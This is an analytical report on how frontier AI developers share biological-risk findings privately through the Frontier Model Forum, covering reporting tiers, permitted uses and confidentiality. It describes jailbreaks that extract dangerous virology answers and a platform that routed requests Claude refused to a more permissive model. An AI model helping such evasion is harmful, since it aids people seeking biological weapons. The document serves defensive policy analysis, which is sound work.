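# Confidential information-sharing on biological threats among frontier AI developers

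## Why AI companies share biological-risk information in private

Frontier AI developers, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, test those models for knowledge and skills that could help someone cause biological harm. They publish only some of their findings. Since March 2025, six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have had a voluntary agreement to share some of the unpublished material with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that they fund. The agreement's text is not public, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from the Forum's statements.

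Suppose a safety researcher at one of these companies finds a jailbreak (an input that gets past a model's safeguards) that makes the company's model answer questions about growing a dangerous virus. The researcher suspects it also works on rivals' models, since rivals train their models on much the same text by much the same methods. The company can fix its own model and say nothing, but this leaves any other affected models vulnerable. It can publish the jailbreak, which warns its rivals but also makes it available to everyone else. It can also warn its rivals privately and publish later or not at all.

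Private warnings of roughly this sort began before the agreement. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, a Frontier Model Forum notice of 28 March 2025, describes early briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about malicious users. The Forum also said it had helped notify researchers at the other firms, but did not say whether any of the jailbreaks concerned biology.

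### What a developer can see

A biological safety evaluation tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone cause biological harm. In a December 2024 taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, from red-team exercises, in which experts act as attackers and try to get harmful information from the model. It also described controlled studies with human participants. Researchers often use these to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other resources such as web search. In a hypothetical study, if 40% of volunteers with the model completed a stand-in laboratory task, compared with 30% of volunteers with only a search engine, the uplift would be ten percentage points. The comparison group matters because a model can score well on a benchmark by reciting textbook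 facts that people could have found with a search.

Outsiders can run benchmarks on a released model, but they mostly cannot repeat the developer's own tests. Developers run many of these on the trained model before adding safeguards, and the public never gets access to that version. The developer is therefore one of the few who can know what the model would do if its safeguards failed.

An AI company knows a good deal about how its safeguards fail. An outside researcher may find a jailbreak, but only the company can check its records to see how many people have used it and what they asked for.

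Suspicious use of a company's models is the hardest information for outsiders to reconstruct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on activity the company had disrupted, contains five biological cases, and Anthropic wrote that it knew of no private company that had made such evidence public before. The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier (a program that screens requests) blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it a new or enhanced property, on the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer its models. The platform's developers had programmed it to use a competitor's model for requests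 that Claude, Anthropic's model, would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developers then added a test to check that prompts of the kind Claude normally rejects went to a more permissive model instead.

A rival company receiving the biology questions would have seen no sign that another company had already refused to answer them. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI labs and with government authorities, but did not say which channel it used.

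Anthropic was careful not to claim that the scientists in its five cases meant harm. The same biology experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One account's messages often give a firm too little evidence to judge intent, which is another reason to share information with other firms that may have served the same person.

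AI companies keep some biological-risk information private because publishing it can create two hazards. An information hazard is the risk that true information, such as the text of a working jailbreak, helps someone cause harm once it spreads. An attention hazard is the risk that publicity draws harmful actors to an idea they might have overlooked. A company could create an attention hazard without giving any instructions, just by announcing that its model is unusually good at one step in making a pathogen. In its March 2025 brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum weighed these hazards against the benefits of openness, which lets other researchers repeat an evaluation, compare it with their own and criticise its methods, and gives the public more reason to believe the result. Private exchange among developers keeps some of the scientific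 benefit but does little for public trust.

By late 2026, developers were treating biological capability as a current risk. Anthropic wrote that tests had clearly placed its 2025 models well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could not give the same assurance for its current models. It said it had restricted a wide range of biology queries on Claude Fable 5 and other recent releases as a precaution. Agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, add to the concern. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that they could take the first steps in operating specialised biological software, which could lower the expertise a user needs. However, Panjabi (2026) pointed out in *I served as the White House’s top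 biosecurity official* that an attacker must still obtain synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that AI has not yet removed those obstacles.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (2023) announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. They asked it to work on best practices and safety research, and to build "trusted, secure mechanisms" through which companies, governments and others could exchange information about AI risks. They said it would follow the disclosure practices of fields such as cybersecurity. The companies that signed voluntary commitments with the White House that year similarly promised to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and to establish or join a forum for developing common safety standards, according to the text reproduced in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments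 to the White House?* (2025).

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* list. Membership has stayed at six since then, and Meserole (2026) named the same companies in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress in June 2026 as the Forum's executive director. To join, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a documented record of safety work, and intend to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–2025.

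The Forum's biology working group is older than the agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, it draws on the member firms' own biosafety and biosecurity staff and on outside specialists in fields from virology to pandemic preparedness. The annual report describes the group's expert meetings as "bi-monthly", which could mean twice a month or every two months. They cover threat models (accounts of who might cause harm, and how), evaluations, safeguards, and the thresholds at which a model's abilities call for more testing or stronger protection. The meetings contributed to three public briefs: the taxonomy of evaluations, the guidance on reporting them, and a May 2025 paper on thresholds.

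These meetings are separate from the confidential channel. Outside experts attend them, and much of the guidance they produce is public, whereas the 2025 agreement initially covered only member firms. The meetings probably still make the channel more useful, because a company can more easily warn a rival about a dangerous biological capability if the two have already agreed on what counts as one.

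### Why rivals would warn one another

An attacker needs only one model's safeguards to fail. The platform in Anthropic's first case shows that people already use software to search across models for one that will comply.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Its numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Six firms have the same flaw in their models, and each firm fixes it within a week with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all six have fixed it by the end of the week is

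0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or 26%. If each firm's probability rises to 0.95, the chance becomes

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

or 74%. An improvement that looks modest at any one company nearly triples the chance that an attacker finds no open model among the six.

By the same arithmetic, the company that found the flaw can do little alone. If it is certain to fix its own model but tells no one, the other five companies each still have an 80% chance of fixing theirs within a week, and the chance that all six models are safe is 0.8⁵, about 33%. If it warns the others and this raises each one's chance to 95%, the chance that all six are safe is 0.95⁵, about 77%, so most of the gain comes from the warning. This probably understates the case for sharing, since a company that has never heard of a flaw is unlikely to have an 80% chance of fixing it within a week.

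The assumption most likely to be wrong is that each firm succeeds or fails independently of the others. Firms that use similar defences, or that receive the same warning on the same day, will tend to succeed or fail together. For a given success rate, that makes it more likely that all six are safe at once. If all six always succeeded or failed together, faster fixing would raise the chance that all are safe from 80% to 95%, a much smaller gain than under independence.

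The calculation also wrongly assumes that every fix is complete and that every model is equally useful to an attacker. In Anthropic's second case, classifiers blocked a researcher from using the company's stronger models to plan experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals, so the researcher spent weeks working with its weakest class of models. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Someone who has to fall back on a weak model gets less useful help, even though the model still answers.

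The calculation also covers only six firms. If a seventh developer never receives the warning and has, say, a one-in-five chance of fixing the flaw on its own, the 74% falls to about 15%. Models that anyone can download are a harder problem, because their makers cannot recall the copies. Some of these models may have gained their abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it similar abilities. Meserole warned Congress that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Prompt warnings among the six firms would not prevent that.

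The Forum says the exchange is for public safety. The companies' position suggests that they also have commercial reasons, though they have not stated any for the agreement. A company that blocks more biology requests than its competitors may lose legitimate scientists to them, and it loses fewer if they add the same restrictions. If investigators traced a catastrophe to one company's model, all of the companies would probably face regulation and public anger.

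### Why they might keep quiet

A firm that sends a warning has to confirm the flaw and write it up, but other firms get the protection. In narrow self-interest, each company does best by receiving the others' warnings and sending none. If all six companies chose to free-ride in this way, no warnings would be shared. Repeated exchange helps, since a firm that expects to need a warning next month has a reason to send one now. But that works only if members can tell who is withholding warnings, which is difficult because a silent company may have found nothing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, makes the related point that developers will keep taking part in a sharing body only if it demonstrates its value to them.

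Rivals could also learn more from a warning than the sender would like. Describing how a safeguard failed partly explains how it works, and a report on a worrying capability may reveal what an unreleased model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists competitive disadvantage, regulatory penalty and legal liability as fears that quickly erode the value of sharing.

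One legal fear is that competitors that exchange information may attract antitrust scrutiny, which is the concern behind *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Meserole told Congress that industry needs clearer guidance on what both antitrust and export control law allow. Another fear involves incident reporting, which is formal notice to a public authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has occurred. The Frontier Model Forum argued that companies would rationally tell their rivals less about near misses if doing so also obliged them to report those near misses to a regulator. This is plausible, but it is also what one would expect a body funded by the companies to argue, and a company that simply wanted to keep regulators uninformed could make the same argument.

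Sharing also increases the risk of leaks, since any firm that receives a working jailbreak could leak it through a careless employee or an intruder. If each of five recipients had a 1% chance of leaking it (another assumed figure, again treating the firms as independent), the chance of at least one leak would be about 5%. A leak could do more harm when more material is shared, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, reported that members had shared whole repositories of jailbreaks.

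The harm a leak can do depends on what is leaked. The text of a jailbreak is of little use against the six firms' models once all of them have patched it. But a detailed finding about which step in making a pathogen someone could learn from a model may stay dangerous for years, and no software update can withdraw it. Companies therefore have reason to be more guarded with one another about biology than about jailbreaks.

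## How biological test results are sorted into public, restricted and private

On 18 March 2025, ten days before the six companies announced their agreement, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief advising its members on how much of a biological safety evaluation to reveal, and to whom. The brief divides the contents of an evaluation into three reporting tiers. Tier 1 is for the public, Tier 2 is for trusted networks of experts, and Tier 3 is for the few parties that have to act on the information. The Forum called the scheme "preliminary thinking" among its members, and members are not required to follow it.

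The Forum says information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that its spread will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard, so anyone who is unsure should keep it restricted. It did not define high confidence or say who should judge it. In practice, the company that ran the test usually decides, and it also has a commercial interest in how the result looks.

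### What goes in each tier

Most of Tier 1 resembles the outline of a scientific paper. The Frontier Model Forum wants public reports to give the research question and the general field, such as virology, so that other researchers can see what the test covered without learning anything harmful. Reports should also name the kind of test and, for a benchmark, include one sample question with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. If people took part, reports should describe their training in biology and their experience with the model, because results from doctoral students and beginners mean different things. The main findings are also public, including accuracy scores, the human baseline, and the general level of risk before and after the developer added safeguards. Reports should also state the study's limitations to help prevent misreading. Under certain conditions, Tier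 1 also includes the names of the models, sample tasks and the method of analysis.

Tier 2 recipients include government agencies, trusted researchers, key vendors, third-party facilitators and other AI developers. They may see a fully specified threat model, which sets out who might attack and how. Experts need it to discuss the threat in technical detail, but an attacker could read it as a plan. For the most severe threats, the Forum would keep it mostly private. Detailed methods belong in Tier 2 because they can include hazardous datasets or a company's own benchmarks. The Forum says the detailed methods of uplift studies in particular should stay within trusted networks or remain private. Tier 2 also includes detailed interpretation of the results, so that other experts can criticise it without the public learning which findings matter most to an attacker. It also covers model enhancements,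 the techniques evaluators use to get the strongest performance out of a model, including fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) and scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools).

The Forum judged that the risks of sharing Tier 3 information outweigh the benefits, even among trusted contacts. A specific vulnerability, meaning a way to exploit a particular model, should go only to those who can use the information to make a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency. Tier 3 also covers the data a company used to make its model better at a biology benchmark, and private evaluation datasets.

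A vulnerability can leave Tier 3 once the developer has patched it or after a set period, which the Forum suggested should be 12 months. In the meantime, a company may tell its trusted network that a model is exploitable, as long as it does not say which model or how. The time limit prevents a company from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it, but it could also mean that details are released while the flaw can still be exploited.

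Some of these placements protect property as well as safety. A benchmark that contains nothing dangerous can be placed in Tier 2 because a company paid to develop it. An outsider who learns only that the material is restricted cannot tell which reason applied.

### How the result can change the tier

The Frontier Model Forum marks eight of the eighteen items in its summary table with an asterisk to show that the right tier may depend on what the test found. Footnotes extend this to the scientific sub-field and the description of participants. For example, naming the model is normally good practice, but the Forum would leave the name out if the test found an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. Elsewhere, it allows evaluators to name a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts may then help reduce the danger. The Forum does not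 say which rule applies when a publicly available model has a serious weakness.

If a result shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general findings, such as the overall level of risk.

Some experts the Forum consulted argued that developers should be more open when they make an inability claim, a claim that a model cannot do some dangerous thing. They reasoned that results from a test that found no dangerous ability reveal little sensitive information. They also argued that outsiders need enough detail to check such a claim, since a developer may use it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The Forum reported this view but did not adopt it as a rule.

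The argument is good, but it doesn't account for later models. A developer will probably want to reuse its test, and published questions may end up in the next model's training data and inflate its score. A fine-tuning method that failed to make a weak model dangerous may work on a stronger one. These objections apply to publishing test questions and enhancement methods, not to publishing the sample size, success rates or uncertainty in the estimate.

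### An invented uplift trial

Suppose a company recruits 100 adults who have never worked in a laboratory. It asks them to make a harmless teaching strain of bacteria glow green, a classroom exercise that stands in for more difficult genetic work. Half of them may use the company's unreleased model, with its safeguards switched off, and the other half have only a search engine. If 10 of the 50 people with the model succeed, compared with 9 of the 50 without it, the uplift is

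20% − 18% = 2 percentage points,

a difference that chance could easily produce. If 30 of the 50 people with the model succeed, the uplift is

60% − 18% = 42 percentage points.

The table applies the Forum's rules to both outcomes. The Forum gave no worked example, so several entries in the last column are interpretation.

| Part of the report | Uplift of 2 points | Uplift of 42 points |
|---|---|---|
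| Research question and field | Public | Public, perhaps without the sub-field |
| Participants | Public | Public, perhaps in less detail |
| Name of the model | Public | Restricted if it would point attackers to a weakness |
| Sample task | Public | Public after redaction, or trusted networks |
| Method of analysis | Public | Public in outline, with sensitive details for trusted networks |
| Main finding | Public, with success rates | Public as a general risk level, perhaps without success rates |
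| Limitations | Public | Public |
| Full threat model | Trusted networks | Trusted networks, or private if the threat is very severe |
| Full protocol and scoring rules | Trusted networks | Trusted networks or private |
| Analysis of where the model helped | Trusted networks, with a public summary | Trusted networks, with a shorter summary or none |
| How the company enhanced the model | Trusted networks, with hours of effort public | Trusted networks or private |
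| Fine-tuning data | Private | Private |
| Unpublished evaluation data | Private | Private |

With the larger uplift, the public could no longer see the success rates, the sample task or the model's name, which it would need to check the company's conclusion. Readers might learn only that the company rates the risk as high and that the sample was small.

The 42-point result shows a dangerous capability, but it is not yet a vulnerability, because the company had switched off the safeguards. If staff later found a prompt that got the same help from the finished model, that prompt would start in Tier 3.

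With only 50 people in each group, the 2-point result has a 95% confidence interval of about −13 to +17 percentage points, so the trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit. A company that used the trial to support an inability claim would be overstating the evidence, and readers could see this only if they had the trial's numbers.

A real trial had the same difficulty. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work on tasks that modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Among those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling the results for all the tasks, the researchers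 estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues published all of this, along with the criteria for passing each task, and disclosed that the models ran without safety classifiers. The Forum helped to fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. The paper gives more detail than the Forum's guidance recommends for uplift studies, as the experts who wanted more openness about reassuring results would have hoped. It is unclear whether the board would have approved as much detail if the models had made a large difference.

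### What readers of public reports see

When disclosure rules depend on a test's result, developers tend to publish reassuring results with the supporting evidence, and worrying results with less evidence or not at all. The public reports are therefore not a representative sample of test results.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the filter could be. Suppose companies run 100 tests, of which 80 are reassuring and 20 alarming, and publish 90% of the reassuring results but only 30% of the alarming ones. The public sees 72 reassuring results and 6 alarming ones, so about 8% of published results are alarming, compared with 20% of all results. Of the 22 unpublished results, 14 are alarming, so someone who knows that a test took place but finds no published result can infer about a 64% chance that the result was alarming.

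Withholding only the worrying results can therefore create the attention hazard it was supposed to prevent. A company could avoid sending this signal by hiding that it ran the tests or by withholding more of its reassuring results, but the public would then know even less.

In practice, the filtering looks milder than this and seems to remove details more than main findings. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own trials for Claude 4 found notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections. Anthropic disclosed this result in its public report on the model. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) uses the trial as an example of a test whose value may be limited if outsiders cannot examine its methods.

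Zhang and colleagues also published a large effect in their study of computer-based biology tasks. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and 89.6% of the participants with access gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. The researchers acknowledged that this created an attention hazard but published anyway, arguing that concealment would hide a fast-changing risk and slow the work on protections. They left out any instructions that could help an attacker. Their paper is good evidence that researchers can publish an alarming result responsibly, but it is weak evidence about what a developer would do, because they did the study at Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities and had no frontier model to defend.

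Developers' own commitments give them wide discretion over what they share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that aims to inform government authorities when a model's critical capabilities pose an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company decides what to tell them and does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports.

### The dispute over model enhancements

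The experts who advised the Frontier Model Forum disagreed about whether evaluators should publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, according to the Forum's footnotes. Many favored publication, but the argument against it was that it could draw malicious users' attention to dangerous abilities and help them misuse models. The Forum found too little agreement to put the methods in Tier 1, so it placed them in Tier 2. It suggested that a public report might still give the number of hours spent or a general principle, such as the use of tools. The brief's summary table is not quite consistent with this suggestion, since it puts even "high-level" enhancements in Tier 2.

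Publication matters most when the result is reassuring. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators did not try very hard, and outsiders cannot tell which without knowing what the evaluators tried. STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria, addresses this problem. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts on it from government, companies, universities and civil society. For full credit, a company must describe its methods in great detail, including its fine-tuning data, prompt design and limits on computing time. The Forum would restrict most of these details, and it puts fine-tuning data in Tier 3.

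McCaslin and colleagues noted that moderately sophisticated attackers could use many enhancement techniques. If so, hiding the ordinary ones gains little. The case for withholding a specialised biology dataset is stronger, because attackers would find one much harder to assemble.

This dispute matters more now that developers are testing agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) recommends evaluating whether agents can carry out long workflows and rebuild restricted biological tools from published papers. Scaffolding largely determines what an agent can do, so a public report without it leaves out much of the experiment.

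### Withholding details without hiding that they exist

Several proposals from outside the Forum would let companies restrict sensitive details while telling the public that they had done so. Under the standard from McCaslin and colleagues, a company can omit these details from its report if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body. Readers then know that someone other than the developer has seen the details. Several developers already share many evaluation details with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), so the main change would be the public statement.

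*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted researchers who want to repeat the study, and a registered restriction. Under the last of these, researchers record that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen or a defence exists. The Forum's Tier 3 also allows later release, but it has no register, so outsiders cannot count the results that companies withhold. In the invented example of 100 tests, a register would show that 22 results existed but were not public. It would not remove the attention hazard, because an attacker could read the register too.

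*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a similar compromise for outside reviews of AI companies. The developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the review.

The Forum also gave no procedure for deciding who counts as trusted, though it listed types of recipient. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants supported a division similar to the Forum's, with general insights for a broad audience and detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted access to depend on a recipient's security clearance or legal mandate, which would take part of the decision away from the companies.

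### Tier 3 and the 2025 agreement

The 2025 agreement appears to contradict Tier 3. According to the brief, companies should not share specific vulnerabilities even with trusted networks, which include other AI developers. Under the agreement, as the Frontier Model Forum described it, competitors may exchange vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks. Sharing threat models or detailed findings about dangerous capabilities does not conflict with the brief, since Tier 2 allows other developers to see them.

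Read literally, the brief discourages sharing jailbreaks, which the agreement is meant to make possible. But the brief is advice and the agreement is voluntary, so a company that never shared a jailbreak would comply with both.

The best way to reconcile them is to look at why the Forum restricts Tier 3. It allows disclosure to those who are responsible for guarding against a risk and need the information to make a decision. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each of those companies meets that test because it has a model to fix. If a flaw affects only one model, a competitor can do nothing about it, and telling them adds another place from which it could leak. But the company that finds a flaw may not know whether it affects other models until it has tested its rivals' models or asked them to check.

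The rule on timing helps less. The Forum permits wider sharing once a patch has dealt with the risk, so a company could patch its own model and then warn the others. But the Forum wrote that rule as though each vulnerability affected only one model. When five other models have the same flaw, the first company's patch removes only part of the risk, and the brief does not specify which companies must patch their models before wider sharing is allowed. Waiting 12 months would make the warning nearly useless.

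The agreement's protections may also justify an exception. Tier 2 is a broad category that includes vendors and outside researchers, whereas the agreement began with six firms. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum added that recipients may use what they receive only for defined safety and security purposes. A footnote in the 2025 brief already makes such an exception for private datasets, allowing evaluators to share them through trusted networks such as the Forum. A similar footnote for vulnerabilities would remove most of the contradiction.

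The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have changed the three tiers since its March 2025 brief. Its publications list, which runs to July 2026, includes only that version of the brief. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* restates the tiers unchanged, and neither its February 2026 *Progress Update* nor its May 2026 brief on information sharing mentions them.

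## What the 2025 agreement lets members share and use

The reporting tiers sort biological information by who may see it. The 2025 agreement, initially open only to member firms, covers what they may share and how recipients may use it. The unpublished contract may define its terms more broadly or narrowly than the Forum's public summaries do.

In its March 2025 announcement, the Frontier Model Forum said it had spent the previous year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define the scope of the exchange and set up legal protections. All the members signed the agreement. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that every member was party to a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". The phrase suggests a contract separate from the terms of membership, so a company could perhaps belong to the Forum without signing it.

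The Forum is a 501(c)(6), a US tax category for business associations. According to its *Our mission* page, a board of members' representatives oversees the Forum, so the companies that signed the agreement also oversee the body that runs it. If one member accused another of misusing a warning, both would have a representative on the board.

### The three categories

The Frontier Model Forum requires shared information to relate to at least one of three categories:

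- Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs built to make a model go wrong), data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data) and other attempts to get past safeguards.
- Threats are those "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". The examples are potential threat actors, attack vectors (the routes an attacker might take) and cyber-threat indicators (traces of an attack, such as a suspicious network address).
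- Capabilities of concern are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are abilities related to CBRN threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy, which is a model's capacity to act without human direction.

The announcement mentions biological weapons only under capabilities of concern, but information about biological risk can fall into any of the categories. It also limits the exchange to matters unique to frontier AI, so a report of a stolen virus sample would not be covered if no AI model was involved.

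The definitions have barely changed, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page still used the 2025 wording after May 2026. In its February 2026 update, the Forum said members could share "information and artifacts" related to jailbreaks, which suggests a company may send the working prompt as well as a description of it.

The Forum argues that the narrow scope lets it bring together the teams that build defences and spare them low-value reports. This is an advantage in a voluntary scheme, because a safety team that receives many irrelevant alerts will soon stop reading them. However, some useful information may not clearly fit any category.

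### The nine permitted uses

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a list of nine purposes for which recipients may use what they receive. The table summarises them. Its last column is an interpretation of how each purpose might apply to a shared jailbreak that gets a model to answer dangerous virology questions.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do | Possible use of the jailbreak |
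|---|---|---|
| Threat detection | Improve detection and build intelligence about attackers, solely for safety and security | Look for patterns among the accounts that tried it |
| Safe model development | Inform safety-specific development, including with synthetic training data that addresses known gaps | Generate variants and train the model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for safety and security incidents | Decide in advance who can restrict biology answers if the prompt spreads |
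| Model evaluations | Inform tests that identify or reduce safety and security risks | Try the prompt on every new model |
| Safeguards | Improve defences against known methods of attack | Adjust a classifier to catch the prompt |
| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and enables independent evaluations | Study why it works on several models |
| Internal guidance | Inform policies and compliance procedures directly related to AI safety and security | Shorten the deadline for fixing such flaws |
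| Monitoring | Better detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or potential misuse | Set an alert for similar prompts |
| Vulnerability assessment | Find and fix weaknesses in the recipient's own systems | Run the prompt against its own models |

The Forum says recipients may use the information only within these categories. It does not publish a list of forbidden uses, but this restriction implies that members may not use the information to make a model more capable in general, set prices, time a product launch or win over a rival's customers.

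The limits on use restrict what a company can do internally with shared information, which a promise of confidentiality alone would not. Direct competitors have the most to gain from exploiting each other's secrets. If a warning reveals how a rival's safeguards work, the recipient may use it to strengthen its own defences but not to design a competing product.

The same limits protect competition. If companies learned one another's launch plans through safety warnings, they might compete less hard, which would concern antitrust authorities. Limiting what companies can share and how they can use it makes this less likely, especially if the people who receive the information do not set prices or choose launch dates.

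Members will still gain some commercial benefit from shared information. If a company trains its classifier on variants of a shared jailbreak and the classifier gets better at distinguishing hostile questions from harmless ones, the company can turn away fewer legitimate scientists and may attract more paying customers. That benefit is a by-product of a permitted use, and a rule strict enough to prevent it would also prevent the improvement in safety.

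The agreement limits safety research less than any other permitted use. Research into why a model became good at a dangerous laboratory skill may show both how to suppress the skill and how to reproduce it. A member that shares such knowledge would struggle to prove that a rival had used it for the wrong purpose, since engineers cannot forget what they have learned. The sender's most reliable protection is to leave out any secret the recipient does not need.

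### Three invented cases

The virology jailbreak is clearly a vulnerability under the public definitions, but it may be harder to decide how urgent it is. In November 2026, the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the rating combines scores for capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The method covers only cyber jailbreaks, and the Forum did not announce a biological version alongside it. A biological version would be harder to test, because evaluators can run malicious code on an isolated computer but may need a laboratory trial to learn how much a virology answer helps.

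Suppose a company expects its next model to score 30% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but the model scores 50%. One such test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with money from a fund that the Frontier Model Forum now manages. According to the Forum, the test has 322 questions, which cover practical problems in virus research and include original photographs and microscope images. With that many questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so luck would not explain the jump.

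This finding fits under capabilities of concern. The definition requires only a potential for large-scale harm, so the company need not show that anyone has misused the model or that the score would translate into uplift. But the definition sets no threshold, so one company might report a 20-point jump that another would consider ordinary progress. Rivals have nothing to patch, but they may have similar models in training and can use the warning to test them sooner.

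They would also want to know what caused the jump. If the cause was a collection of laboratory protocols in the training data, a rival could remove similar material from its own data or look for more of it. The agreement appears to permit removing the material but not using it to build a more capable biology model. The company could reduce the temptation by sharing only the test result, but the warning would then be less useful.

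The third case is a customer who seems to be seeking a weapon. Suppose someone with a valid paid account spends weeks asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the model refuses every time. The Forum defines threats as attempts to break into or manipulate the models themselves. This customer has authorised access and has not tried to trick the model, so they do not meet that definition, although most people would call them a threat. The refusals also reveal neither a vulnerability nor a new capability.

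Slightly different facts would bring the case within the definitions. If the customer had used a jailbreak, the company could report the prompt as a vulnerability and perhaps the customer as someone trying to manipulate the model. If the customer had hidden their location to get round a regional ban, their access would be unauthorised. The platform in Anthropic's first biological case might qualify for that reason, since it served scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. Read literally, the definition depends on how someone gained access to the model or tried to manipulate it, not on what they wanted to make. An attacker who uses a legitimate account and does not try to manipulate the model could therefore fall outside it.

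Some evidence supports a broader reading. Shared information only has to "relate to" a category, and a request for help with a biological weapon arguably relates to a capability of concern. The permitted uses include profiling threat actors and detecting potential misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* says shared data may include online identifiers, users' prompts, the model's outputs, and timestamps and technical details associated with "suspected misuse". The Forum therefore expects some information about users to pass through the channel, although that information might only accompany reports about jailbreaks.

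A member could probably share the customer's case if it could connect the case to a model's weakness or dangerous ability, but the agreement's public wording would give a cautious company lawyer a reason to say no. The member could still warn its rivals without using the agreement, but the agreement's protections would not apply.

It is also unclear what a recipient could do with the warning. Searching its own records for the same person fits under monitoring, but none of the nine uses mentions closing an account because of a rival's warning or telling the police. The contract may cover this elsewhere, since confidentiality agreements often allow disclosures that the law requires.

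### Confidentiality between rivals

A warning can expose trade secrets, private information about customers, or dangerous biological information. Companies can often protect trade secrets by editing them out, but this does not work when the secret is what they want to share. The Frontier Model Forum lists safety classifiers among the material its framework is designed to handle. A rival could save months of work by studying one, and an attacker who obtained a copy could test prompts against it in private until one got through.

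Sharing customer information raises a different problem, because most suspicious users may be innocent. Suppose a company screens one million users, ten of whom are seeking a weapon. The screen flags nine of those ten and one in every thousand of the others. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,009 people flagged are seeking a weapon. If human reviewers then clear 99% of the innocent people and none of the nine, about 19 remain, ten of them innocent. If the company shared all 19 names with the other five companies, each innocent user could lose access to six companies' models because of one company's mistake.

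The Forum says that most of the shared information is technical and does not relate to individuals. People can ask the Forum to correct or delete their data, but it may refuse some requests, such as when it has a legal or business obligation to keep the data. Someone who does not know that an AI company has reported them is unlikely to ask.

The safest way to handle hazardous biological information is to share as little of it as possible. In the virology case, the sender could share the jailbreak prompt without the answers it produced, because recipients can test the prompt on their own models.

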